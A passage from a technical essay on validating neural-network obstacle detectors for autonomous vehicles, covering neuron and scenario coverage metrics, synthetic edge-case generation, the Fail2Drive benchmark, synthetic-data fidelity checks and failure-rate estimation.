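Besides the number of images, another problem is that somebody has to supply the right answer for each photograph, whereas the aircraft system has a table with the right answer for every input. Rounding would not work either, because two images can be almost identical pixel by pixel even when only one of them contains a distant pedestrian.

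A team could instead render and check one image for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of its ten conditions. This would cover every combination, but each one stands for countless real scenes that differ in ways the ten conditions do not describe.

### Neuron coverage

Some researchers have looked for a denominator inside the network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The denominator is the number of neurons, which is known exactly. The metric is based on code coverage, which is of little use here because almost any input runs all of a network's code. Early results suggested that neuron coverage helped produce more varied tests.

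Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* that a few inputs from the training data can reach 100 percent neuron coverage. They propose stricter criteria, modelled on a rule for aircraft software that requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. In their version, a pair of tests must show that a change in one neuron, or group of neurons, affects a neuron in the next layer.

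Later studies tested whether neuron coverage predicts how many faults a test set will find. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared test sets on five networks and four image datasets. They grouped similar mistakes and counted each group as one fault, so that repeated mistakes would not inflate the count. Coverage did not correlate with the number of faults found in natural images. Earlier support for such metrics had come mostly from adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network.

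A measure of how much the images differed from each other was a better guide to faults. It can help a team choose which images to test, but it has no maximum that would count as complete coverage.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They also found that searches guided by coverage find fewer defects than searches that follow the network's gradients, which show how to change an image so that the error grows fastest. However, retraining a network on the results of the gradient search did not repair the defects that the coverage search had found. The coverage search can therefore generate useful additional tests, even if the coverage percentage is a poor measure of how complete the tests are.

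Newer metrics have tried to describe the network's behaviour more precisely, but one of them has no denominator. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, so it has no upper limit. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra tests can even lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The metric's designers proposed ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In the paper's experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42 percent.

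For validation, neuron coverage is mainly useful as a cautionary example. Its original version has a fixed, known total, which the list of edge-case types lacks, but covering more of that total did not reliably reveal more faults.

### Exercised conditions and safe behaviour

Coverage over operating conditions faces a similar objection. Stefani and colleagues call their own metric an "exercising criterion" because a cell counts as covered after a single scenario, whether or not the system behaved correctly. They compare this with a software engineering model in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's state and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first of these conditions.

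If the team tests each of the obstacle detector's 240 ODD combinations once, coverage is 100 percent, even if the detector fails every test. Passing every test would still be weak evidence about any one combination. Under the zero-failure bound, the team would need 299 successes and no failures for each combination to support a 1 percent limit on its failure rate, or 71,760 tests in total. The examples within each combination would also have to vary as real ones do.

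One test per cell makes more sense in conventional software, where testers assume that inputs using the same part of a program will either all fail or all succeed. For a neural network, the cell "person, unlit street, rain" contains people the detector finds easily and others it misses, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the street or the rain. Ryan and McDermid's objection to human categories therefore applies to every cell in the count.

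Cells also count equally, whether they come up every day or once in ten years. A team could test 239 of the 240 combinations and report 99.6 percent coverage, even if the missing one carries most of the risk. Stefani and colleagues would allow a team to leave out very unlikely cells if the certification authority agrees. This would save effort, but the frequencies of rare situations are so uncertain that the team could leave out the edge cases the tests are meant to cover.

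These metrics can still help engineers find gaps in testing. An empty cell proves that no test has reached a condition the team considered relevant. In the VerticalCAS study, the program listed the missing cells, and engineers can turn each one into settings for a new scenario. Reasoning about average failure rates would not produce such a list. The result is most useful when coverage is low, because an empty cell gives a reviewer a specific reason to ask for more tests, while full coverage is only a weak reason to stop testing.

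This defence works only for conditions on the list. Fog was not among the labels in Sahu and Carlan's railway study. If it had been, the metric would have counted every pair with fog as missing.

Synthetic data are well suited to filling gaps in coverage because a developer can specify the exact combination of conditions that is missing. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a scene that the driverless-vehicle company Nuro generated from a plain-language description to fill such a gap. Applied Intuition, which sells testing software to driverless-vehicle companies, promotes simulation for the same purpose in *Closing the Gaps* (Viswanadha, 2025).

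The formulas count generated scenes the same way as recorded ones. If 200 of the detector's 240 combinations have real examples and the developers render the other 40, coverage rises from 83 to 100 percent. Reporting both figures would show reviewers that coverage of one-sixth of the combinations depends entirely on the quality of the rendering.

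## Generating synthetic edge cases and checking them against real data

The obstacle detector's developers have to choose how to generate images for the 40 combinations of conditions they have never recorded, then check whether the detector responds to those images as it would to real ones.

### Ways of making a test case

Developers can render a scene from scratch, alter a real recording, ask a generative model for a new scene, or have language models write scenarios for a simulator to run. Individual tools vary, but the methods compare roughly as follows:

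| Method | Control | Labels | Realism | Ability to surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered simulation | Exact | Exact | Limited by the library of objects and the model of the sensors | New combinations of objects in the library |
| Altered recordings | Good for one change at a time | Mostly the original ones | High, except where the alteration looks wrong | Low |
| Generative and world models | Approximate | Somebody has to check them | High to the eye | High, within what the model has learned |
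| Language-model agents | Exact once the scenario exists | Exact, from the simulator | The same as the simulator's | Moderate, with a tendency to repeat themes |

In rendered simulation, an engineer places three-dimensional models in a virtual street and a program calculates what a camera would record. Because the program has the position of every object, it correctly labels even a person in dark clothing whom a human labeller might overlook. The engineer can also move one pedestrian by half a metre without changing anything else. However, the virtual street contains only what somebody has modelled. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues warn in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* that networks trained only on synthetic images may do worse on real ones, and recommend training on a mixture of both.

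Altering a recording, as Sahu and Carlan did by adding artificial fog and snow, keeps most of the real image. The original labels usually remain valid, although thick fog can hide an object so completely that no detector could find it. Other tools rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions so that the vehicle can take a different path through it. According to Waymo (2026), purely reconstructive methods produce visibly flawed images when the new path is too far from the recorded one, because the cameras did not capture that part of the street.

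Waymo now also uses a world model, a generative network that produces a scene and continues it as the vehicle drives through. The model builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and outputs camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with lasers. Engineers can change how the vehicle drives, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a scene in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

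Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos, so the model can show situations that Waymo's fleet has never encountered. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. Waymo calls the results hyper-realistic but doesn't report comparing how its driving system responds to generated and real scenes. For an elephant, that comparison would need lidar recordings of real elephants near a road.

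Mobileye's Genario works from failures that the company's mining system, Meteor, has already found. It recreates a failure as a photo-realistic scene and then varies the obstacle's shape, size and position, the road layout, the light and the weather. Mobileye uses the results for training and intends them to extend real data, not replace them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the aim of the training as reducing

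max over s of (average error over G(s)),

where s is a named scenario, such as a motorcycle rider facing oncoming traffic, and G(s) is a source of variations on it. Training then concentrates on the scenario with the worst average error, and the averaging prevents one odd or mislabelled image from dominating.

G(s) can contain both retrieved and generated scenes, and Meteor also uses it to decide whether a failure is reproducible. If most of the scenes are generated and the generator draws motorcycles badly, the network may fail on every variation and the failure will look systematic. A few real examples would help rule this out.

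### Agents that write scenarios

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, automated the writing of scenarios with two language models that run on a laptop. The system under test was a simulated robot in a round room, which had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. The process is a loop:

1. One language model reads a description of the room, the robot and the safety requirements, and writes four layouts.
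2. A second, different model criticises the layouts, and the first model revises them.
3. The simulator runs each layout 50 times.
4. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions, or reaches less than 75 percent of the tiles on average, the first model writes variations on that layout. Otherwise it reads descriptions of recent layouts and has to write something different.

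Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot failed more often and had more collisions in the layouts from the language models. One of the worst had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, where the robot collided 89 times and ran out of time in 15 of the 50 runs. Because each layout has a written description, engineers can group similar failures and add "dense cluster near the start" to their list of types.

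Part of the advantage may come from crowding. The language models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed. Both random generators placed one to 20 tiles, but one used one to ten obstacles and the other used five to ten. Some layouts exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, so a failure there might lie outside the intended operating conditions. A random generator that always filled the room to the limit would be a better comparison because it would show how much obstacle placement adds.

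The language models also assessed difficulty unreliably. They described one layout as blocking the most direct routes, but the robot completed it without a collision or failure. Their layouts repeated certain patterns, such as circles, T-junctions and straight barriers, and covered less of the room than random placement did. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to supplement random generation. They acknowledge that it has no absolute measure of coverage, and suggest switching between language models to reduce repetition.

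### Fail2Drive

A benchmark released in April 2026 shows how much a driving model's performance can change when familiar elements appear in unfamiliar forms. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 200 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA, with an average length of 219 metres. The routes form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and driving task, but one uses a standard CARLA scenario and the other changes it. The changes belong to 17 new scenario classes in four groups:

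- harmless additions that the vehicle should ignore, such as a construction site in another lane
- unfamiliar obstacles that it should steer around
- unfamiliar reasons to slow down or stop, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian
- situations that need unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

They tested seven learned driving models and a rule-based program, running each three times and averaging the results. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, gives the relative change as 100 × (changed − standard) / standard.

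| Driving model | Success on standard routes | Success on changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based program | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

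The success rates of the seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8 percent in relative terms. In absolute terms, their average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63 to 48 percent. The researchers had extended the rule-based program to handle the new scenarios, and its high score shows that nearly all of these scenarios have a solution.

The pairs make it easier to find out why a model failed. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision cannot explain its errors. When the researchers removed the cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, its combined driving score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to avoid cones rather than obstructions in general. In another scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The scores of the four strongest models fell from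 nearly perfect to zero. One of them, TransFuser++, uses lidar, which can measure the distance to a wall whatever picture is on it.

The size of the drop depends on the scenarios the researchers chose. For the four strongest models, the combined score fell by 53.6 percent when the situation needed unfamiliar behaviour, but by only 7.2 percent when it involved an unfamiliar reason to slow down. A benchmark with more animal scenarios and fewer blocked roads would have produced a smaller average drop. The 22.8 percent figure therefore measures sensitivity to these changes, not how often a vehicle would fail in traffic.

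Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. The claim that it is necessary is plausible for models that learned to drive in CARLA. But a network trained on real photographs might fail in CARLA because of how the simulator draws things, and still work well on a real road.

Even within the simulator, a failure can have a different cause from the one the scenario suggests. When the researchers partly covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's rate of stop violations rose from 6 to 33 percent. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped further from the line, which CARLA penalises. Someone who looked only at the scores might wrongly conclude that it couldn't recognise partly covered signs.

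### Known gaps and unknown types

Synthetic data work best when the developers already know what is missing. Moustafa and colleagues separate two kinds of problem in a region of the ODD, such as pedestrians at night. There may be too few examples to judge the network, or enough examples to show that it performs badly. They accept a region o if

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α,

where s is the network's performance, τ is the target and 1 − α is the required confidence. When a region fails because it has too few examples, developers can generate test images for it. When the network performs badly, they can generate training images and test again. In either case, somebody has already named the region.

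Finding an unknown type of edge case is harder, though a generator can help. A simulator with 50 objects, 20 positions and ten kinds of weather can produce 10,000 combinations, and no engineer will have thought about each one. Fail2Drive, for example, includes a mailbox on the centre line of a road, which an analyst might never have listed as a hazard. PlanT 2.0 swerved as if the mailbox were a traffic cone at a construction site, even though it did not block the model's path.

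The same simulator will never show a fifty-first object, and its output contains no sign that one is missing. World models can produce a wider range of things, but nobody has a list of what they can and cannot produce. Measures of variety do not solve this problem. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) proposes a diversity score that estimates how much the scenarios in a synthetic data set differ from one another. A set with many different vehicles, road layouts and kinds of weather could score well but contain no animals.

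A team could test whether a generator can find new types of edge case by withholding some of the types the team already knows. Suppose the obstacle detector's developers describe 43 of their 63 types to a language-model agent and withhold the other 20. If the agent produces 15 of the 20, it is more useful for finding new types than an agent that produces two. The result would not show what share of the unrecorded types the agent could find, because the 20 hidden types all appeared in an ordinary recording and the language model may have read about many of them.

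### The same generator for training and testing

If one generator supplies both training and test images, a detector can score well by learning the generator's artifacts. For example, a generator might draw a faint, unnaturally sharp outline around every wheelchair. A detector trained on these images may learn to detect the outline instead of the wheelchair. It will then find almost every wheelchair in new images from the same generator but may miss wheelchairs in real images. Keeping the training and test images separate does not prevent this, because both sets contain the outline.

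Researchers have made a similar mistake with scenarios. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that earlier CARLA benchmarks generally used scenarios from the models' own training, so a model could succeed by memorising them. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenario definitions or new objects.

The practice is also common outside driving. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers of generative AI. Some used the same or similar models to make training and evaluation data, and others used one model both to write the tests and to mark the answers. Some interviewees worried that this could amplify a model's biases and hide problems that a more varied evaluation would reveal.

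A team should therefore reserve at least one generator for testing and keep its images, object models and settings out of training. A company that trained on Genario's scenes could not use more scenes from Genario as independent evidence that the training had worked. Generators from different companies may still have been trained on the same videos or use the same purchased 3D models, so the team also needs real examples that were not used in training.

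### Four kinds of fidelity

The developers need to know whether the detector's results on synthetic images carry over to real scenes, whatever the source of the images. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of fidelity. Each compares a synthetic image with real images that have the same scenario description, a list of what the scene contains.

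| Kind of fidelity | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Input-value | The pixels |
| Latent-feature | The values inside the network, at chosen layers |
| Output-value | The network's output, such as the positions of the objects it detects |
| Safety-aware | The part of the output that matters for safety |

The first three allow a small difference, up to a limit that the tester chooses. For safety-aware fidelity, the safety-relevant parts must be the same. If f is the network, S(·) keeps only the safety-relevant part of its output, and x′ is a synthetic image made from description d, then x′ has safety-aware fidelity if

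S(f(x′)) = S(f(x)) for at least one real image x with description d.

Suppose a network has to trigger emergency braking, and the description lists a near car and a distant one. Only the near car matters for braking, so drawing the distant car badly does no harm. If the network misses both cars in the real image but only the distant one in the synthetic image, the synthetic test fails the definition because it doesn't reveal the danger. If the network misses the near car in both images, the synthetic image passes because it raises the same safety concern as the real one.

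The definition also explains why photo-realistic images can mislead. Two images may look identical to a person and still produce different outputs from the network. Cheng and colleagues show that images with similar pixels are guaranteed to produce similar outputs only if the network is robust to pixel differences of that size. Similar values inside the network do not guarantee similar outputs either.

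One weakness of the definition is that it requires only "at least one real image" with the same result. Suppose the detector finds 99 of 100 real pedestrians who fit a description and misses the other. Any synthetic image of such a pedestrian then satisfies the definition, whether or not the detector finds the pedestrian. The detector could miss the pedestrian in half of a generator's images, and every image would still pass. To detect this, a team has to match individual synthetic images with individual real ones, or compare failure rates.

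### Calibrating a generator

Cheng and colleagues also propose a way to improve a generator without changing how it works inside, which is useful for commercial products that do not reveal their methods. They add an adjustable filter after the generator and search for the settings that minimise

Σ loss(safety-relevant output on the real image, safety-relevant output on the filtered synthetic image),

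where the sum covers a set of matched pairs. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 if the two outputs agree and 1 if they differ.

The researchers selected 90 street photographs from KITTI and made three synthetic versions of each by changing its style. One version imitated the look of CARLA, and the other two came from a generative model that kept the edges or the depth of the original. They treated any object below a certain size in the image as too distant to matter. Then they ran three standard object detectors on each pair of original and synthetic images and counted the relevant objects that a detector found in only one of the two.

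The filter adjusted contrast, brightness and sharpness, each from 0.8 to 1.2 times its original value in steps of 0.1, giving 125 possible settings. Depending on the detector and the synthetic version, the best setting gave between 3 and 19 percent fewer inconsistencies than the worst. One of the 125 settings left the images unchanged, so calibration cannot have reduced inconsistencies by more than this. The choice of generator made a larger difference. For one detector, the lowest count was 215 inconsistencies with the CARLA style and 592 with the depth-based images.

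Even the best combination in the experiment left 105 inconsistencies in 90 images. The best settings also differed between detectors, and the settings that best reproduced the safety-relevant output were often not the ones that best reproduced the whole output. A team that retrains its network should therefore repeat the fidelity check, because the old settings may no longer suit the network.

In this first demonstration, Cheng and colleagues chose the best settings and counted the inconsistencies on the same 90 pairs, so performance on new scenes could be worse. They also started from real photographs, which kept every car in the same place. A developer usually has to build a scene from a description, which proved much harder. When ChatGPT described the photographs and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew new pictures from the descriptions, the researchers could not precisely control the number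 or position of the cars, so they had to compare the detectors' miss rates for nearby objects instead.

### A check on 2,000 pairs

The obstacle detector's developers could run a matched-pair check as follows:

1. Choose real encounters with reliable labels that the team has not used for training.
2. Recreate each one in the generator, with the same obstacle, distance, position and light.
3. Run the same version of the detector on both.
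4. Count a miss only if it matters for safety, by a rule chosen beforehand.

Suppose they do this for 2,000 encounters and get these invented results:

| | Synthetic: missed | Synthetic: detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real: missed | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Real: detected | 30 | 1,930 | 1,960 |
| Total | 58 | 1,942 | 2,000 |

The detector misses 40 real obstacles, and 12 of those misses (30 percent) do not occur in the synthetic version. It misses 58 synthetic obstacles, and 30 of those misses (52 percent) are spurious because the detector handled the real encounter correctly. This mismatch is not visible in the overall miss rates, which are similar at 2.0 percent for real obstacles and 2.9 percent for synthetic ones, and which make the synthetic test seem slightly cautious.

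Overall agreement is no better as a summary, because when failures are rare, most of the agreement comes from easy cases. The two results agree in 1,958 of the 2,000 pairs, or 97.9 percent. A generator whose obstacles the detector always found would agree in 1,960 pairs, or 98 percent, without reproducing a single miss.

A spurious miss wastes engineers' time and may lead them to retrain the network on a problem that exists only in the generator. A real miss that the synthetic test does not reproduce is more dangerous, because the team could release a detector with a fault that its tests cannot reveal. The effect of either error on an estimated failure rate also depends on how often the situation occurs and how much weight the team gives it.

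The estimate of 30 percent is uncertain because it comes from only 40 misses. If the misses are independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share that the generator fails to reproduce runs from about 17 to 47 percent. The developers should also look at each of the 12 misses that it failed to reproduce. If ten of them show people in dark clothing, the generator may be adequate for most obstacles but not for these people.

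### Comparing activations and whole data sets

A team may not have exact pairs, only one collection of real images and another of synthetic images that show similar scenes. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) propose two checks for this situation in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, with a camera system that marks the track in front of a driverless regional train as their example.

The first compares average performance on the two collections and requires the difference to stay below a threshold. The generator in the 2,000-pair example would pass with a threshold of one percentage point. Schnitzer and colleagues consider this check insufficient by itself because the result depends heavily on which images are in the collections.

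Their second check looks inside the network. Every neuron produces a number, its activation, for each image. The team records the activations at chosen layers for both collections and measures the distance between the two distributions:

distance(activations on real images, activations on synthetic images) ≤ threshold.

A large distance means the network processes the two collections differently, even if it scores equally well on both. This could reveal a problem like the outline around the wheelchairs. The collections need to be similar in other respects, since a collection with more rain would produce different activations even if the generator were perfect.

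The check cannot establish safety-aware fidelity, because similar activations do not guarantee the same output. It also compares whole collections, so a few badly drawn wheelchairs among thousands of well-drawn cars would hardly change the distance between them. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds to a team of experts in safety, AI and railways. A useful threshold would be the distance between two collections of real images, for example from different days.

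Medical researchers are developing related checks. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) describes a statistical tool that compares the structure of synthetic and real images. The tool's developers tried it on mammograms and are discussing its use with the US Food and Drug Administration. They want a clinical trial with synthetic data to reach the same conclusions as one with patients. As with safety-aware fidelity, the conclusions people draw from the images matter most.

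### How practitioners check synthetic data

In practice, many teams do much less. In 2024, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 developers of generative AI and ten experts in its responsible use, from 14 American organisations. The developers mostly checked synthetic data by looking at samples, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". A few ran small studies with specialists such as doctors. One team relied on the generator's own confidence in its output, which the interviewee admitted was circular.

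Looking at samples catches obvious faults. One developer who had asked for a range of cultural stereotypes found that all the responses were about tacos, and traced the problem to a single example in the instructions. But team members judged samples differently, and there were soon too many images or texts to inspect. Another developer said that colleagues did not want to check samples because everything was so urgent.

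Most of the developers worked with text, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about cameras on cars or trains. Inspecting synthetic images by eye also has a weakness for perception networks, because a person judges whether an image looks real to people. Someone scrolling through synthetic images would also miss the haze that drivers barely notice but that made a perception system fail.

### Types with no real counterpart

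All comparisons with real data are difficult because developers most need synthetic images of the types that have the fewest real images. The obstacle detector's recording contains one example each of 37 types, so each of these types can provide only one pair for comparison, and types that nobody has recorded can't provide any.

For those types, fidelity is extrapolated from more common scenes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that, to be of practical use, their method has to assume that an assessment based on paired data also holds for scenarios without real data. A generator that reproduces the detector's mistakes on cars in daylight may not do so for wheelchairs at night, where small reflections from metal could matter more than overall brightness.

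The best reply is to test single effects physically. Suppose the developers want to simulate a person in a wheelchair on an unlit street in the rain. They may be unable to record enough such encounters, but they can stage simpler ones:

- a person in a wheelchair by day, to check how the generator draws the shape and the movement
- an empty wheelchair in the headlights at night, to check the reflections from its frame
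- an ordinary pedestrian in the rain, to check the drops on the lens and the loss of contrast.

They then render each staged scene and compare the detector's responses, as in the 2,000-pair check. If the generator reproduces the separate effects correctly, they have some reason to trust it when it combines them. Written scenarios make this easier. The layouts in Hodge and colleagues' study specify the position and size of every obstacle, so engineers could build them in a real room. The researchers plan to investigate this.

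The reply depends on the generator capturing any interactions between the effects. For example, none of the three staged scenes would show headlights reflecting off a wet wheel onto a wet road. The team can reduce this risk by staging pairs of effects as well. Five effects, each present or absent, give 32 combinations. If the team stages the five single effects and the ten pairs, the generator must still cover the 16 combinations of three or more.

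A second check is to hold back entire types. The developers could calibrate the generator on 62 of their 63 types, test its fidelity on the remaining one, and repeat this for each type. This measures how well the calibration carries over to a type it did not use. However, the recording has only 100 edge cases, and if the detector missed 20 of them, the check would depend on just those 20 real misses. The results may also not hold for types that have not appeared in a recording, since these are likely to be rarer and the generator may have learned from far fewer examples of them.

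## Turning synthetic test results into a failure rate

The obstacle detector's developers now use their generator to render 1,000 scenes of the 63 listed edge-case types, and the detector misses the obstacle in 20 of them, a failure rate of 2 percent. As with Wiesbrock's cats and dogs, this figure depends on the mix of test cases. The detector won't necessarily miss one obstacle in 50 on the road, where 999 encounters in 1,000 are ordinary. To get a failure rate in operation, the developers have to weight each result by how often the situation occurs.

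### The weighted failure rate

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure per scenario (pfs) as the probability that an automated vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. If testers divide the scenarios into n groups, then

pfs = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ,

where θᵢ is the probability of failure in group i and Opᵢ is the probability that a scenario in operation belongs to that group.

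The formula works if the groups include every scenario. A list of edge-case types doesn't, so the developers need another term for the types nobody has seen. They have no test results for those types, and the cautious assumption is that the detector always fails on them:

failure rate ≤ Σ (frequency of type × failure probability for type) + missing mass × 1.

Edge cases have a total frequency of 0.001 in the recording. The Good-Turing estimate assigns 0.00037 of this to unseen types, which leaves 0.00063 for the listed ones. Suppose reviewers have checked 30,000 ordinary encounters and found no failures, so the zero-failure bound for these is 0.0001. For the listed edge cases, 20 failures in 1,000 tests give a 95 percent upper limit of 0.029 on the failure rate.

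| Kind of encounter | Frequency | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0000999 |
| Listed edge cases | 0.00063 | 0.029 | 0.0000183 |
| Unseen types | 0.00037 | 1 | 0.00037 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.00049 |

The total is about one missed obstacle in 2,000 encounters, and three quarters of it comes from unseen types. More synthetic tests would hardly change the total. After a million tests with the same 2 percent failure rate, the upper limit for the listed types would be 0.0202 and the total would be 0.00048. Even a detector that never failed on a listed type would still have a total miss rate of 0.00047.

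The total is not a 95 percent upper limit. The missing mass is a point estimate, and replacing it with the upper limit of 0.0009 from Li and colleagues' betting method would double the total to about 0.001. Each limit in the sum also has a 5 percent risk of being wrong, so with three limits, the guaranteed confidence that all of them hold is only 85 percent.

The calculation also assumes a perfect generator, meaning that the detector fails as often on rendered edge cases as on real ones. If it failed ten times as often on real ones, the total would be 0.00065. The calculation further assumes that the 1,000 tests are independent and that the types are mixed in the same proportions as in operation. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 test scenarios of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from these only in objects that didn't affect how the vehicle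 should drive. A developer who counted all 52 as independent tests would greatly overstate the evidence.

A failure probability of 1 may be too pessimistic, since a detector will probably recognise many people and objects of a kind it has never encountered. The 37 types seen only once provide some evidence on this, because they stand in for the unseen types in the Good-Turing argument. If the detector missed four of those 37 when it first encountered them, the estimated contribution of unseen types would be 4/100,000, and the total would fall to about 0.00016. This estimate is valid only for a version of the detector that has not trained on the 37 recordings, and it is imprecise because it rests on only four failures. Without such evidence, the developers have no basis for assuming a failure probability below 1 for unseen types.

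### From missed obstacles to crashes

Converting a rate of missed obstacles per encounter into a crash rate requires knowing how often encounters occur and how often a miss leads to a collision. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safety case often has to link a component's failure probability to exposure and severity, and that their own examples do not yet do so. Suppose the vehicle has one encounter every two miles and one miss in 100 leads to a collision. The total of 0.00049 misses per encounter then corresponds to about 2.4 collisions per million miles. The encounter rate and the share of misses that lead to a collision are both invented here, and real values would need their own evidence.

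The kind of failure also matters, because a false alarm causes a needless stop while a miss can kill someone. Test records do not always separate the two. Salako and Muhammad show that when records give only the number of failures, even a method designed to be conservative can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Errors in the assumed frequencies

Each type contributes its frequency multiplied by its failure probability to the failure rate, so if the frequency is off by a factor of five, so is the contribution. The developers saw a person in a wheelchair at night once in 100,000 encounters. At that frequency and a failure probability of 0.029, the type accounts for 0.29 misses per million encounters. If it really occurs once in 20,000 encounters, it accounts for 1.45 misses per million. That frequency is consistent with the recording, since the confidence interval for a single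 sighting extends to one in 18,000.

Scenario frequencies also differ between places and periods. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an autonomous vehicle in two operating domains that share a road network but differ in how often safety-relevant scenarios occur. It treats the probability of failure per scenario as a separate unknown in each domain, although the vehicle is the same.

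Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show that a single average can hide poor performance in some situations. Their method divides the ODD into situations, keeps a separate estimate for each, and weights the estimates by how often the situations occur. They applied it to a standard object detector on 10,000 real street images. The detector found 65 percent of the people overall and 65 percent in clear weather by day, but only five out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

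Those 22 people make up fewer than one in 1,000 of the people in the images, so they barely affect the average. If a tenth of the people a fleet encountered were in such fog, the same detector would find only about 61 percent of people overall, and that estimate would depend heavily on those 22 examples. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, the overall estimate stayed the same, but its stated uncertainty was 21 times that of the simple average. They also found that mislabeling even a few clear-day results as fog visibly raised the estimate for fog.

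### Scenario-based and mile-based testing

If scenario frequencies are so uncertain, a developer might prefer to test by driving on real roads, where scenarios occur in their natural proportions. Zhao and colleagues call this mile-based testing. In scenario-based testing, the developer picks groups of scenarios and tests each one deliberately, usually in simulation.

Scenario-based testing may find more faults, but the number of faults is a poor measure of safety because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which would each cause a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing 100 of these would prevent about one failure every 50 years, while repairing one bug that causes a failure every five years would prevent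 about ten.

To compare the two kinds of testing, Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software engineering. The vehicle has one fault, which causes a failure in a random scenario with probability q. If a test reveals the fault, the developers repair it completely, and the pfs becomes zero. After t mile-based tests, the expected pfs is

q(1 − q)ᵗ.

For scenario-based testing, let tᵢ be the number of tests in group i and dᵢ the chance that one of them reveals the fault. The expected pfs is then

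q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ.

When the fault is spread evenly over all groups, so that every dᵢ equals d, scenario-based testing is better only if d is greater than q, which means the chosen tests have to be harder than random driving.

A fault confined to one group gives a less obvious result. Take 100 groups and 10,000 tests, and suppose the vehicle fails in 1 percent of the scenarios in the faulty group. The chance of finding the fault depends on how common that group is:

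| Faulty group's share of operation | 10,000 mile-based tests | 100 tests in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 63% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither scenario-based nor mile-based testing is always better. Scenario-based testing is better when the faulty group is rarer in operation than in the test plan, and mile-based testing when the group is more common in operation.

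Because edge cases are rare, scenario-based testing has an advantage over driving, as long as the list of scenarios includes the type that triggers the fault. If that type isn't listed, the planned tests will miss the fault, though driving might still reveal it. The model also assumes that repairs are perfect, which is doubtful for a neural network because retraining can introduce new failures.

Ordinary driving deserves attention too. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90 percent of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. In the worked example, ordinary encounters contribute five times as much to the total as the listed edge cases.

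### Importance sampling

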